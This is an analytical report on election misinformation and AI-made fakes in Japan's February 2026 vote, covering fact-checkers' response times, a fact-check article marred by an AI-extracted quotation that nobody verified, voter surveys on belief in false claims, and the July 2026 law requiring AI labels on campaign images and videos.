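| Claim | Posted | Verdict | Days | Reach recorded by the JFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saitama's governor promised the best prefecture "for foreigners" to live in | 13 September | 15 September | 2 | 530,000 views |
| Takaichi said she could not guarantee peace "from tomorrow" | 23 November | 25 November | 2 | 13,000 likes |
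| Takaichi announced the end of pensions | 13 November | 17 November | 4 | 8.2 million views |
| Aircraft trails are dangerous chemicals | 16 November | 20 November | 4 | 119,000 views |
| Media ignored a climate "award" criticizing Japan | 11 November | 24 November | 13 | 573,000 views |

The median time from post to verdict is four days. Five checks are a small sample, and an editor may not have noticed a claim until well after it was posted. The JFC may also have worked faster during the election. But with a four-day wait, a false post from Wednesday 4 February would have received its verdict on polling day, after many people had voted early.

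### Prebunking before polling day

Prebunking explains common deception techniques to people before they encounter them, so fact-checkers don't have to rush to rebut each new post. Before the February vote, the JFC published an article on the kinds of false information that tend to spread as polling day approaches.

A similar JFC article, published on 4 September 2026 before the election for governor of Okinawa, shows how this works. Nezu sorted past cases into four types:

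- **Fake images and videos of candidates.** A poster-style image of the Okinawa candidate Genta Koja carried a slogan his campaign had not written. It also contained an AI tool's SynthID watermark.
- **Invented records and promises.** Posts in the 2024 Hyogo governor's race claimed that a victory for Kazumi Inamura would give foreigners the vote in local elections. That was not among her promises, and she denied it.
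- **Clips without their context.** In 2025 users accused the governor of Miyagi of supporting burial instead of cremation. In the debate they cited, he had gone on to say that he had completely abandoned the idea.
- **Claims of fraud.** Broadcasters sometimes name a winner before officials have reported any votes. Users call this proof of rigging, but the broadcasters are making forecasts from early-voting data and other information.

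The article then told readers to check official campaign sites, watch the original recording, trace an image's source and confirm that a news outlet really published a report attributed to it. In February, this advice would have helped with false quotations or invented news reports, but it would have been less useful against invented citizens such as the elderly women who praised Takaichi.

Fraud claims are especially suitable for prebunking because they recur in much the same form, whereas nobody could have predicted a video of two party leaders dancing with fans. General warnings can add to the liar's dividend. The Okinawa article partly avoids this by teaching readers to find a source rather than just telling them to distrust what they see.

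The JFC acts early because it believes people who encounter a false claim first tend to accept it. In a survey it conducted with GLOCOM, a research center at International University of Japan, respondents judged 15 false claims to be correct 51.5 percent of the time on average. This shows why prevention might be worthwhile, but the survey did not measure whether the JFC's articles prevent people from believing false claims.

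### What Furuta claims for fact-checking

According to Furuta's slides, fact-checks slow the spread of a false claim, make it less likely to spread again, fill gaps in search results, supply teaching material, and give lawmakers and researchers documented cases to discuss.

The first is the most relevant to a 12-day campaign and the hardest to support. The JFC acknowledges that most of its articles spread less on X than the claims they address. In November 2024 all its articles and videos together drew six or seven million views (its English and Japanese reports differ). The single post about pensions passed that figure within four days, although a view on X may be only a glance.

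There is a better case that fact-checks help through search results. In October 2022 the JFC debunked the theory that aircraft trails are chemicals sprayed to poison people. Searches about the theory had mainly returned sites that endorsed it, but the JFC's article came to rank high and brings in thousands of readers a month. Rumors of election fraud return at every election, so an old article can help there too. But an article that takes several months to rise in search results is little use against a new clip posted in the last week of a campaign.

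The activity report acknowledges the limits of fact-checking. People who spread falsehoods outnumber fact-checkers, work faster, can make money from it and readily use AI, while fact-checkers are short of money and had made little use of AI. Fact-checkers also correct one claim at a time, but a false story may support a wider belief that survives the correction. Furuta therefore wants fact-checking to be combined with education, better official information, research and legal rules.

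### The statement that Akiko Oishi never made

The JFC article containing the error appeared on 5 February 2026 and examined what party leaders had said in six debates. It attributed to Akiko Oishi of Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing opposition party, a statement that was not in the recordings. The fullest public account is *日本ファクトチェックセンター、衆院選の党首討論記事で実在しない発言を掲載* (2026), a summary of the JFC's incident report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

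Furuta wrote the article himself. On 27 January, the first day of official campaigning, he put transcripts of the debates into NotebookLM, Google's AI tool for answering questions about documents, and told it to extract statements that could be checked objectively and scientifically. It produced 15, none of them Oishi's. The editors compared all 15 with the recordings. They chose two of Takaichi's statements to rate and decided to explain the context of two others, one by Takaichi and one by Fumitake Fujita of the Japan Innovation Party, the LDP's coalition partner.

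All four statements came from the ruling side. To avoid seeming to check only the government, Furuta ran a second extraction, and its output included the false Oishi statement. He added the statement to the draft without comparing it with the video or recording the AI's output in the newsroom's tracking sheet. No one was clearly responsible for editing the article. After a cursory check, Furuta decided to publish it.

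| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 January | First AI extraction |
| Late January to early February | Editors check the first 15 statements; second extraction goes unchecked |
| 5 February | The JFC publishes the article |
| 8 February | Polling day |
| 21 June | A reader complains and makes five demands |
| Late June | The JFC deletes the Oishi statement, apologizes and publishes a correction |
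| July and August | The reader sends 36 further questions |
| 25 November | The JFC publishes its incident report and prevention plan |

The article stayed uncorrected for almost five months, until the reader complained and the JFC removed the invented statement within days. Japan Fact-check Center's *2026年衆院選 党首討論記事の訂正に関する報告書と再発防止計画の公表について* (2026), the notice accompanying the report, does not repeat the invented words, which avoids spreading them again but makes the possible harm to Oishi harder to judge. It is also unclear how many people read the article before the vote.

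### Further faults in the article

Only one of the reader's five demands concerned Oishi, and the other four asked for more favorable treatment of Takaichi or Fujita. The JFC accepted some of the criticism.

| Statement | What the reader wanted | What the JFC did |
|---|---|---|
| Oishi's supposed statement | Retraction and apology | Removed it and apologized |
| Takaichi on defense spending | Withdrawal of "misleading" and an apology | Kept the rating, reworded it and added a link to the US defense strategy |
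| Takaichi on local finance departments | Withdrawal of "misleading" | Reworded the rating |
| Fujita on medical costs | "Almost accurate" and an apology | Removed "basis unclear" and linked to government figures |
| Takaichi on the consumption tax | "Almost accurate" | Made no change |

Furuta's handling of Fujita's statement was a serious fault unrelated to AI. Fujita had said that medical costs would reach 80 trillion yen in 15 years. Furuta already knew of a government projection of 80.2 trillion yen in medical benefit spending for fiscal 2040. An expert told him that such data could be read in several ways, and he wrote that the basis for Fujita's figure was unclear, without showing readers the projection. The prevention plan called this inappropriate. Readers who disagreed with Furuta's interpretation should at least have been able to see the number.

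The rewording addressed two smaller problems. The JFC normally writes "misleading and inaccurate", because it classes misleading claims as "inaccurate". Furuta had shortened the phrase to save space, which left readers unsure whether the shorter version was an official rating. Readers could also easily confuse "basis unclear" with the rating "baseless".

The investigation also found that staff had not fully recorded who checked the AI's output, when or how, and that they kept research material in several places, so colleagues could not retrace the work. The article mixed fact-checks with explanation and skipped steps that an ordinary fact-check goes through. The JFC had no rule about who should edit the editor-in-chief's work.

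The center's August 2024 guidelines already barred staff from publishing AI-written text as it stood and required a person to confirm the facts first. The incident report acknowledged that Furuta's article broke these rules. Japan Fact-check Center's *衆院選党首討論での訂正、報告書と再発防止計画を公開* (2026), a newsletter sent on 29 November, opened with an apology for a missed check during AI extraction. The apology describes the Oishi error fairly but leaves the other faults to the linked report.

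### The new rules

The prevention plan has nine measures:

1. The author and the editors each check quotations and figures against the original recording or document.
2. Every article except a routine notice has at least two editors besides its author.
3. At least two editors approve the evidence, context, reasoning and rating before publication.
4. Staff treat AI output as unchecked material. They record the tool, prompt and date, and tell readers when AI played a central part, such as selecting statements.
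5. Staff record who checked each source.
6. Articles belong to one of six categories, and only fact-checks carry ratings.
7. Fact-checks carry a label in the headline and the rating in the thumbnail. Other headlines avoid words that suggest a rating.
8. Editors review publication and correction figures every month, and the whole production process at least once a year and after any serious correction.
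9. After a serious correction, the JFC publishes a report and prevention plan, then reports on progress three months later.

The JFC also abolished the mixed format that Furuta had used. Most of the measures were already in force when the JFC announced them. The first measure alone would have prevented the Oishi error, and the second and third make it harder for one senior person to skip the first.

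### Speed against credibility

There is a strong case for using AI during a campaign, because a few editors cannot easily search six debates in 12 days. The first extraction was a sensible use of the tool. The AI listed 15 candidate statements and people compared each with the video, so its mistakes could not reach readers unnoticed.

The second extraction saved little extra time, because someone only had to find one statement by one politician in a recording, or leave it out if they could not find it. Skipping that step led to months of questions, interviews and committee meetings, so it saved no work overall.

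The damage to trust is harder to measure. Furuta had promised to answer accusations of bias through the fairness of his articles, but this one attributed an invented statement to an opposition politician and omitted evidence that supported a government ally. Critics on both sides can now cite a documented error, even against checks that are sound. The invented statement does not make the JFC's other election work wrong, and the organization deserves some credit for publishing a detailed account of its mistake.

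For a fact-checker, that harm outweighs the benefit of a few more articles. The JFC could never match the volume of false posts, even with AI, so its usefulness depends on people believing the checks it publishes. AI is a reasonable way to find claims and sort posts, since a mistake there wastes an editor's time, but it is a poor source for quotations because a mistake creates the kind of falsehood the JFC exists to correct.

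The new rules will slow the JFC's fact-checking during the next campaign. If one of the three editors named on the website writes an article, the other two have to approve it. The Okinawa article already followed this process, with Nezu as author and Fujimori and Furuta as editors. This is manageable for a prebunking article prepared in advance, but much harder when several clips go viral on the same day. The JFC plans to report on its progress in February 2027, shortly before the nationwide local elections that spring.

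## What voters saw and believed

Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University ran an online survey about five false claims from the campaign, starting on the night of 8 February, just after polls closed, and ending on 10 February. Of the 1,793 people aged 18 to 79 who gave valid answers, 921 (51.4 percent) had seen or heard at least one of the claims.

As far as the published descriptions show, none of the five was an AI-made fake, so the results don't measure how many people believed the red logo video or thought the AI-generated elderly women were real supporters.

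### The five claims

The magazine of 明るい選挙推進協会 printed the results for each claim. The table's last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of all respondents who had come across a claim and believed it.

| False claim | Had met it | Believed it, among those who had met it | Met and believed it, among all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condominium prices have soared because foreigners buy them as speculative investments | 44.0% | 89.6% | 39% |
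| Closing the Children and Families Agency would pay for tax cuts | 15.6% | 72.8% | 11% |
| A video of the audience at a CRA street speech was AI-generated | 11.8% | 67.0% | 8% |
| CRA co-leader Tetsuo Saito said that there is something more important than people | 10.7% | 72.9% | 8% |
| A photograph of Takaichi's street audience showed the New Year's Eve countdown in Shibuya | 5.9% | 65.1% | 4% |

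Only the claim about the CRA audience involved AI, and it falsely described real footage as AI-generated. Two-thirds of the people who had come across the claim believed it. This is the best measurement of voters being misled about AI, since no comparable figure exists for any of the campaign's AI-made videos.

Jiji Press reported that around a quarter of respondents had come across the condominium claim, but the table's figure of 44.0 percent is more likely to be right. The magazine gives a total of 1,585 encounters, counting each person once for every claim they had come across. The exposure rates in the table add up to about 1,580 encounters, but would add up to fewer than 1,250 if the rate for the condominium claim were a quarter.

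### Why reports gave both 80 and 65 percent

Jiji reported that about 80 percent of voters in Ogasawara's survey who encountered the false information thought it was true. A 21 February news item on the same survey, headlined *Japan Survey: 65% Taken in by Fake Election Reports*, put the figure at "more than 65 percent".

The 80 percent is a share of encounters, not of people. Someone who had met three of the claims counts three times. Respondents believed the claim in 1,267 of the 1,585 encounters:

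1,267 ÷ 1,585 = 79.9 percent

The 65 percent figure almost certainly comes from the least believed claim, the one about Takaichi's photograph, which 65.1 percent believed. More than 65 percent believed each claim, but the headline presented that minimum as the result for the whole survey.

Belief can also be measured per person instead of per encounter. The magazine reports that 45.9 percent of all respondents believed at least one claim. Since 51.4 percent had encountered at least one, about 89 percent of those people believed one or more. A headline based on this survey could therefore give 46, 65, 80 or 89 percent, depending on what is measured.

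The condominium claim raises the overall rate of belief from about 70 percent to 80 percent because it accounts for about half of all encounters and had the highest rate of belief. Belief in the other four claims was still high, but they reached far fewer people.

### Television and other sources

When Ogasawara asked where people had seen or heard false information, 32.7 percent named television, 22.7 percent news websites and apps, and 20.0 percent social media. False information from television was believed most often, at 84.9 percent, followed by conversations with friends and family at 82.4 percent and news sites and apps at 80.3 percent. Ogasawara said television news may have helped spread false claims and asked broadcasters to report fact-checks carefully. He also thought the media had probably repeated statements from candidates' speeches and posts without verifying them.

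Rates of belief may differ between channels partly because people encountered different claims on each. If television viewers had mostly heard the claim about condominium prices, which nearly everyone believed, television would have a high rate of belief even if its reporting was no more misleading than that of other channels. People also forget where they heard something, and some may remember a claim from a program that debunked it.

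*偽・誤情報の判別に知識および認知的熟慮が及ぼす影響* (Chuo University, 2026) reports on a web survey for the communications ministry in which people who watched television news tended to be better at judging false information. The researchers suspected that warnings on the news had helped. Younger people and those who relied on the internet were more likely to come across false claims. People who felt anxious about society or shut out of politics were more likely both to come across them and to believe them.

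### The older figure of 51.5 percent

During the campaign, The Decoder cited Shinichi Yamaguchi's finding that 51.5 percent of people in a large survey had believed false news was true. The article did not say when the survey was done, so readers could easily assume that the figure was about the election. Business & Human Rights Centre dates the survey to 2024.

The source appears to be *Innovation Nippon 2024 偽・誤情報、ファクトチェック、教育啓発に関する調査研究*, a GLOCOM report on false information and fact-checking by Yamaguchi, Watanabe and colleagues. It came out in April 2024, nearly two years before the vote. The 51.5 percent that the JFC cites is an average for 15 false claims, none of which could have come from the 2026 campaign.

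A 2025 government survey, which also covered 15 false claims, produced a similar result. *偽・誤情報を信じた人 47.7％に 総務省調査結果* (2025) reports that the communications ministry questioned 2,820 people aged 15 and over between 31 March and 2 April that year. Among those who had encountered the claims, 47.7 percent thought them true or probably true, 26.7 percent thought them false or probably false, and 25.6 percent couldn't say. Like Ogasawara's 80 percent, these figures are averages over encounters.

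The surveys asked about different claims, so their results don't show that belief in false information rose from about 50 percent to 80 percent in a year. A single popular claim raised Ogasawara's average by about ten points. The ministry also let people say that they couldn't tell. It is unclear whether Ogasawara did, and if not, some undecided people would have said they believed a claim.

The ministry ran another survey, *ICTリテラシー実態調査* (2026), three months after the election, questioning 5,640 people between 8 and 13 May. It doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison either, because the ministry changed both the sample and the content.

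In Ogasawara's survey, 6.5 percent of all respondents had shared at least one of the five claims in conversation or on social media, or roughly one in eight of those who had come across any. In the ministry's 2025 survey, 25.5 percent of those who had come across at least one of the 15 claims had passed something on. About half of those in their 30s had done so, compared with 8.5 percent of those aged 60 and over. The ministry's longer list gave people more chances to have shared something, which may explain much of the difference between the two surveys. The most common reason people gave for sharing in the ministry's survey was that the information was surprising.

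### Memory and existing beliefs

Ogasawara surveyed people within two days of the vote, so their memories were fresh. But a claim can sound familiar just because a questionnaire mentions it, especially if it resembles things people have heard for years. A survey can test for this by including an invented claim and counting how many people say they remember it, but the published results include no such check.

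An experiment in the Chuo University research shows that people's answers about what they have seen can shift. Some participants solved puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong and then learned how they had done. On average, they later reported having seen slightly more of a set of genuine news stories than other participants did, although the puzzles could not have changed what they had read before. In the same research, people with a more critical attitude reported seeing more false claims, perhaps because they remembered them better.

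Even if people accurately remember encountering a claim, that does not show it persuaded them. Many people probably thought foreign investors were driving up condominium prices well before the campaign, and a post that agreed with them would not have changed their minds. To distinguish persuasion from prior belief, Ogasawara would have needed to know how many people who had never encountered the claim also thought it was true. If that share were 85 percent, encountering the claim could explain very little of the 89.6 percent.

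All five claims were confirmed falsehoods that had circulated enough to attract attention, so they were probably more plausible or more appealing than most false claims. The 80 percent figure therefore can't be applied to false information in general, and even less to something like an AI-generated video of two politicians dancing. The sample also left out people aged 80 and over and anyone who doesn't answer surveys online.

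### From belief to votes

No published study appears to estimate how many votes false information or AI-made videos changed in the February election. GMO Brand Security and NABLAS counted posts in circulation, and Ogasawara measured what people remembered and believed.

His figures allow a rough upper limit on the effect of one claim. About 8 percent of respondents had come across the false Saito quotation and believed it. Suppose the sample matched the people who voted, and all of those believers had planned to vote for the CRA but switched to the LDP because of the quotation. Without those switches, the LDP would have won 28.9 percent of the proportional vote instead of 36.7, and the CRA 26.0 percent instead of 18.2. The LDP would still have finished first. The real effect must have been far smaller, since many people who believed the quotation would never have voted for the CRA. This limit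 applies only to one claim, and voters came across many others.

Masao Matsumoto's surveys can also help test whether hostile videos turned people against the CRA. If they did, its support should have fallen most among the young, who use social media more. The table compares voting intentions for the proportional ballot just before the July 2025 upper house election and just before the February election, when he surveyed more than 260,000 people. The figures are percentages of all respondents, including the undecided.

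| Age | LDP, 2025 | LDP, 2026 | Constitutional Democrats, 2025 | CRA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 9 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| 30s | 9 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| 40s | 12 | 23 | 6 | 6 |
| 50s | 14 | 25 | 9 | 9 |
| 60s | 19 | 29 | 14 | 16 |
| 70 and over | 25 | 31 | 22 | 27 |

The LDP more than doubled its support among people under 40, but the CRA did no worse with them than the Constitutional Democrats had done seven months earlier. Over the same period, two smaller parties lost support among people under 30, with the Democratic Party for the People falling from 17 to 11 percent and Sanseito from 11 to 4. The main opposition party had few young supporters to lose, so it is hard to argue that anti-CRA videos drove large numbers of young voters to the LDP.

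The comparison could still hide some damage. The CRA combined the Constitutional Democrats with Komeito, so it should have done better than the Constitutional Democrats alone, but it did not among people under 60. Hostile videos are one possible reason, along with the policy concessions that put off liberal voters and the awkwardness of an alliance between old opponents.

The LDP's success also has ordinary explanations. Masamitsu Takahashi of Jiji noted that approval of Takaichi's cabinet had been around 70 percent since shortly after she took office, while support for the LDP itself stayed at about 30 percent. Takaichi then made the election a vote on whether she should remain prime minister. The LDP also signaled that it was open to a two-year suspension of the consumption tax on food, which removed an issue that had hurt it in 2025. Competing opposition candidates split the vote in many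 districts. In Saitama Prefecture, where Sanseito ran candidates in only half of the 16 districts, 43 percent of its supporters voted for LDP district candidates.

Daisuke Furuta of the JFC concluded from the LDP's landslide that foreign influence operations could not be said to have had the power to decide the election. This inference is reasonable for the China-linked accounts, since they attacked the winner. It doesn't apply to domestic videos that praised Takaichi or mocked her opponents, because they supported the winner and could have contributed to the landslide.

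*Efforts to Examine Misinformation and Disinformation Circulated during the Miyagi Gubernatorial Election* (Yamamoto, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 Miyagi residents after the prefecture's October 2025 election for governor. More than 70 percent of voters had come across a set of claims known as the "14 Misdeeds", and nearly half of those said the claims had affected their vote. But people are poor judges of what influenced them. Some may have meant that the claims confirmed a choice they had already made, or that the attacks made them more determined to support the target. A governor's race fought largely over one set of accusations is also a weak guide to a national election with many parties.

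### What experiments with AI videos can measure

An experiment can avoid these problems by showing a video to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who haven't seen it. No such experiment appears to have used the fake videos from the February campaign, so their effect on opinions is unmeasured.

The closest Japanese research, *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026), examines whether people believe AI videos. University of Tokyo researchers asked 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India to rate the accuracy of videos on a seven-point scale and report how unsure they felt. The study compared a strong warning message with the discreet "AI-generated" label that platforms commonly use. The discreet label did little to make people more wary, and the researchers concluded that it may not be enough to stop them from accepting false information. So even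 viewers who saw the AI notice on the original video of elderly women praising Takaichi may have paid it little attention.

Judging whether a clip is real is different from forming an opinion of a politician. A viewer can believe that an elderly woman in a clip is real and still dislike Takaichi, or know that Noda and Saito never danced during their broadcast and still think less of them afterward. To measure persuasion, researchers would also have to ask viewers whether they support the politicians, and preferably ask again a week later, because any effect may fade before polling day.

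Experiments also tend to make people watch the whole video, while someone scrolling through X may leave after two seconds. The number of viewers also limits the effect. Japan has just over 100 million registered voters. If each of the dancing broadcast's 1.6 million views came from a different voter, and the clip lowered support for the CRA among them by a generous five percentage points, national support would fall by less than a tenth of a point.

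Most of the popular YouTube videos about the CRA were negative, and repeated exposure to them could have a larger effect than any single clip. But many may have been ordinary criticism or edited speeches. An experiment on one AI-made clip could not separate the influence of fakes from that of everything else a voter watched.

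## The officials' response and the July 2026 law on AI labels

The best-documented official actions during the twelve-day campaign were warnings to the public. Defense Minister Koizumi warned of callers using an AI copy of his face, and the prime minister's office warned of fake websites. Both warnings concerned fraud rather than election videos. It is unclear what the communications ministry asked of platforms during the campaign, how many posts they removed at officials' request, or whether police arrested anyone over an AI-made election video.

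The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees both elections and telecommunications, had also commissioned tools to counter false information. The program for its March 2026 event, 総務省's *令和7年度 インターネット上の偽・誤情報等への対策技術の開発・実証事業 成果発信イベント* (2026), lists 14 development projects. One of the companies, SEARCHLIGHT, tested its tool for news organizations and fact-checkers during the July 2025 and February 2026 elections. The tool picks out the claims in a streaming video and gathers evidence on each, but leaves the verdict to a person, partly to avoid the risk of censorship. This could save hours on a long political broadcast, but the event program has no figures on how much anyone used the tool in February.

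Some local officials were still studying the problem when the election ended. Miyagi Prefecture, where false claims had spread during the October 2025 race for governor, set up an expert panel on how information spreads during elections. The panel first met on 16 February, eight days after the national vote, according to slides that a Tohoku University AI researcher presented there (鈴木, 2026, *第1回宮城県選挙期間中の情報流通の諸課題への対処に関する検討会*).

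### The law in force in February

Article 235 of the Public Offices Election Law carried the heaviest penalty. Anyone who publishes false information or distorts the facts about a candidate to stop that candidate from winning faces up to four years in prison or a fine of up to one million yen. A prosecutor has to prove that intent as well as the falsehood.

Defamation law protects candidates too, but less than it protects private citizens. Ryoji Mori, a lawyer, explained the test for civil claims to internet companies in 2013. A statement is defamatory if it lowers someone's standing in society, unless it concerns a public matter, serves a public purpose, and is either true or something the speaker had good reason to believe. Even facts about a candidate's private life often count as public matters. A deepfake's maker could hardly claim that the scene was true, but the platform has to decide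 how to handle it, and Mori noted that platforms usually don't know whether a claim is true.

An industry council's guide to handling candidates' complaints, updated in June 2025, explains that a platform can owe damages to the poster if it deletes a lawful post, or to the candidate if it leaves a defamatory one online. When a candidate complains of defamation during a campaign, the platform law lets the platform ask the poster whether they agree to removal. If the poster doesn't object within two days, instead of the usual seven, the platform can take the post down without owing them damages. A platform can also act without waiting if the poster has not displayed the contact details that election law requires, but a username on X is normally enough to satisfy that rule.

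These provisions protect a platform that removes a post, but don't require it to remove one. Two days is also a long wait in a twelve-day campaign. A candidate who complained on Thursday 5 February might have waited until Saturday, the last day of campaigning. If the poster objected in time, the platform would again have had to decide for itself whether to remove the post.

The law offered no clear way to act against the video of AI-generated elderly women praising Takaichi. The video defamed nobody, so the CRA's candidates could not use the special procedure, and Takaichi, the only politician the women mentioned, had no reason to complain. Faster responses by platforms to candidates' complaints would therefore not have helped. Article 235 did not clearly cover praise from imaginary supporters either.

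### A bill agreed in three weeks

The debate about tighter rules grew out of the 2024 race for governor of Hyogo and similar contests, well before the February election, as 竜門 (2026) reported in *選挙SNS法案13日成立へ*. The LDP, the CRA and other parties jointly sponsored the resulting bill and wanted it in force for the nationwide local elections in spring 2027.

The parties reached a deal on 23 June, according to J-CAST, and submitted the bill the next day. A lower house committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, and the full house passed it on 26 June, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bills to Regulate Social Media in Elections* (2026). The upper house committee approved it on 10 July, this time by a majority that included the Communists, according to *Shimbun Akahata*. The Diet enacted the law on 13 July.

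By then the *Shukan Bunshun* allegations had been in the news for over two months. Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026) reported that the law followed claims about AI-made smears in the LDP leadership race and the February election. Internal Affairs Minister Yoshimasa Hayashi, one of the alleged targets, called the new rules "extremely important" for fair elections.

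The law also removes the old special limits on who may send campaign email, so from March 2027 ordinary adults can forward a party's message as freely as they can post a video. The change gives voters more freedom, which Communist lawmaker Tetsuya Shiokawa had called for, according to *Shimbun Akahata*'s report on the lower house committee.

### Which images and videos need a label

The labeling rule is the new Article 142-5. The ministry's side-by-side text of the old and new law sets out when it applies:

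- Someone has used AI to create or alter an image or video.
- Someone distributes it online in material that campaigns for a candidate, or in material meant to stop a candidate from winning. The second kind needs a label only from the day official campaigning opens until polling day.
- The change is more than minor by ordinary standards, and viewers might take the result for something a camera really recorded.

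Whoever distributes the material, whether or not they made it, must make sure that a notice about the use of AI appears correctly on the viewer's screen. Someone who downloads a labeled clip and uploads it again without the label therefore breaks the rule. The text does not specify whether pressing the repost button counts as distribution.

The main exemption covers pictures that no one is likely to mistake for real footage, though officials and journalists sometimes describe it as covering content that is obviously AI-made. The ministry's one-page summary gives illustrations and animation as examples. A cartoon of Noda needs no label, even if it is unfair. It is less clear whether a lifelike video of him needs one if its content is so absurd that viewers would know it wasn't real footage.

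The rule has other gaps. It covers images and video but does not mention sound, so an audio clip of an AI-cloned voice appears to need no label. It also covers only AI. During the 2024 race for governor of Tokyo, people shared a picture of Yuriko Koike speaking behind a banner that said she had graduated top of her class at Cairo University. The JFC found that the banner was blank in the original Nippon TV footage and that someone had added the words. If that person used ordinary editing software, the same edit would need no label in 2027.

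The material's purpose also matters. Courts define election campaigning as acts that help a particular candidate win votes in a particular election, according to a guide to the rules published by the city of Tochigi (栃木市). An AI-generated grandmother who complains about politicians in general would probably fall outside that definition, as would much AI slop, unless it supported or attacked an identifiable candidate. The time limit also excludes attacks posted before official campaigning began, when the China-linked accounts that Nikkei studied were busiest.

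Labels may not help much even where the law requires them. The article does not specify a label's size or wording, so a faint note in a corner might satisfy it. In the University of Tokyo's experiment, discreet labels did little to make viewers warier, and even prominent warnings did not make people better at telling accurate content from false.

### False information and the platforms' duties

The law also gives everyone who uses the internet in connection with an election a duty not to harm its fairness by publishing false or distorted information about candidates. Under the previous version, users only had to try to avoid malicious slander and similar abuses. The new duty takes its main wording from Article 235 but does not require an intention to defeat anyone, so a person who carelessly repeats an invented quotation can breach it without committing the crime in Article 235. The duty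 covers only information about candidates, so publishing a false claim about the CRA's finances would breach it only if the claim also included something false about one of the party's candidates.

Under a new article of the platform law, large platforms must take necessary measures, which they can choose to suit their service, to reduce the harm from illegal, false or distorted information and from anything else likely to damage an election's fairness. The ministry's outline of the law adds that the internal affairs minister must publish guidelines and that platforms must report every year on what they have done. These duties differ from the description in The News International's *Japan enacts new election law mandating AI labels on social media* (2026), which said the law banned both users and platforms from spreading false information.

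Under this duty, a victim no longer has to complain, so it better suits clips like the elderly women's. It may also help enforce the labeling rule, because an AI-made campaign video without the required label breaks the law and so appears to be among the content whose harm platforms must reduce.

In a resolution attached to the bill, lawmakers asked the minister to list examples of measures in the guidelines: suspending monetization, detecting AI-generated content, telling users about it, and giving priority to reliable sources such as official websites, according to Jiji Press' *Lower House Panel OKs Bills on Social Media Use* (2026). Each company chooses which measures to take. The law could bring the most change to X, which, unlike YouTube and TikTok, had no general labeling rule of its own in 2025.

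### A law without penalties

The July 2026 law sets no fine or prison term for leaving off an AI label. Its amendments to the election law's penalty articles only delete offenses, all of them about email. One of these, which remains in force until March 2027, carries up to a year in prison for sending an email that attacks a candidate without giving the sender's name. Article 235 of the election law and defamation law still apply to deepfakes, so a person who fakes a candidate's confession to a crime can face punishment for the falsehood.

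Government officials said they had to balance free speech against the integrity of elections. There is a good case for caution, because "minor by ordinary standards" and "likely to be mistaken" are vague tests. With penalties attached, police could investigate a joke about the prime minister during a campaign, and people unsure of the rule might stop posting satire.

Nikkei offered a second explanation, suggesting that Tokyo may have wanted to avoid the kind of friction that fines under the European Union's Digital Services Act had caused between Washington and Brussels. This is the newspaper's inference, not the government's stated reason, but the risk was real. Most of the platforms that matter in Japanese elections are American. The EU act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide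 annual turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros over matters including its verification badges and advertising archive, and American officials condemned the decision.

Ichiro Aisawa, an LDP lawmaker who co-sponsored the bill, argued that public opinion and users' choice of platform would encourage companies to act. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation* (2026) reported his argument and other lawmakers' doubts that the law would work. The annual reports could support his argument if they let people compare companies. But people rarely leave a platform where their friends and favorite creators are, and a yearly report may appear long after the election it describes.

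J-CAST summed up the bill as having no penalties and leaving matters to the platforms. It interviewed Kazunori Kawamura of Takushoku University, who sits on a ministry study group and wants a framework in which election boards, police and platforms work together. He pointed out that people outside a constituency can now interfere in its election through social media. A small town's election board has little chance of dealing with them alone.

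Parties, candidates and established channels will probably comply most, because they have reputations to lose. Anonymous accounts that want to deceive voters have little reason to label anything. Labels could even help them, because viewers who get used to seeing labels may assume that unlabeled footage is real. Fining individuals would not solve the problem, since identifying the poster would probably take until after the vote. Fining platforms would be more practical, because the companies are easy to find and can act on many copies at once. But they might also delete lawful posts to avoid fines, which is the usual objection to the European approach.

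### Three fakes from February

The law covers only elections announced on or after 1 March 2027. If it had applied in February 2026, it would have treated the campaign's fakes quite differently. The Japan News' editorial *Social Media and Disinformation* (2026), published two days before the vote, cited one of the three fakes in the table, an image on X of Takaichi with her face unnaturally altered.

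| Fake | Would it have needed an AI label? | Would it have breached the duty on false information? |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly women praising Takaichi | Almost certainly | Doubtful, as they mostly express opinions |
| Noda and Saito's dancing broadcast | Probably, if the poster wanted to hurt the CRA's candidates | Arguably, as it shows candidates doing something they never did |
| Altered image of Takaichi's face | Only if someone used AI and the result could pass for a photograph | Possibly, depending on what it implied about her |

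The video of the elderly women is the clearest case. It looked like a real street interview, appeared during the official campaign and urged people to help Takaichi. The original carried an AI notice and might have complied with the law, but the copy that replaced it had no notice. The law does not require the notice to be part of the picture itself. If the original's notice was in the text of the post, a copy of the video could still lack it under the new rules.

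Whether the new law applies to the dancing broadcast depends on what the poster intended and whether viewers would believe the clip. The change was certainly not minor, but a poster who only wanted laughs could argue that the clip was not meant to stop anyone from winning, and that nobody would believe Noda had overturned a desk on television. The second argument is weaker, because the clip began with a genuine broadcast and looked like film throughout. Harumichi Yuasa reportedly said that the old law did not address altered copies of broadcasts. Whether or not it did, the new law has no special rule for them.

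It is unclear whether the person who altered the image of Takaichi used AI or what they wanted viewers to think. An obviously distorted face would probably be exempt from labeling because nobody could take it for a photograph. A subtle change that made her look ill would be much more likely to need a label.

In all three cases, the person who posted the fake would have faced no penalty for omitting the label. The law would have had a practical effect only if X had detected the clips and added its own notices early enough for most viewers to see them.

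### Okinawa, September 2026

Okinawa's race for governor took place two months after the law passed and almost six months before it takes effect. In August, a fake campaign poster of candidate Genta Koja spread on social media, and the JFC reported that it contained an AI watermark. The poster included a promise to build an Okinawa that serves the national interest, a loaded phrase in a prefecture that has argued with Tokyo for decades about US military bases.

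The new law might not have required a label on the poster. A supporter could have chosen the slogan because they thought it was a good message, or an opponent could have chosen it to make Koja look loyal to Tokyo. If the poster was an attack, it would have needed a label only once official campaigning had opened. It might also have been exempt as an illustration, since a poster is plainly designed, though the face on it could still pass for a photograph.

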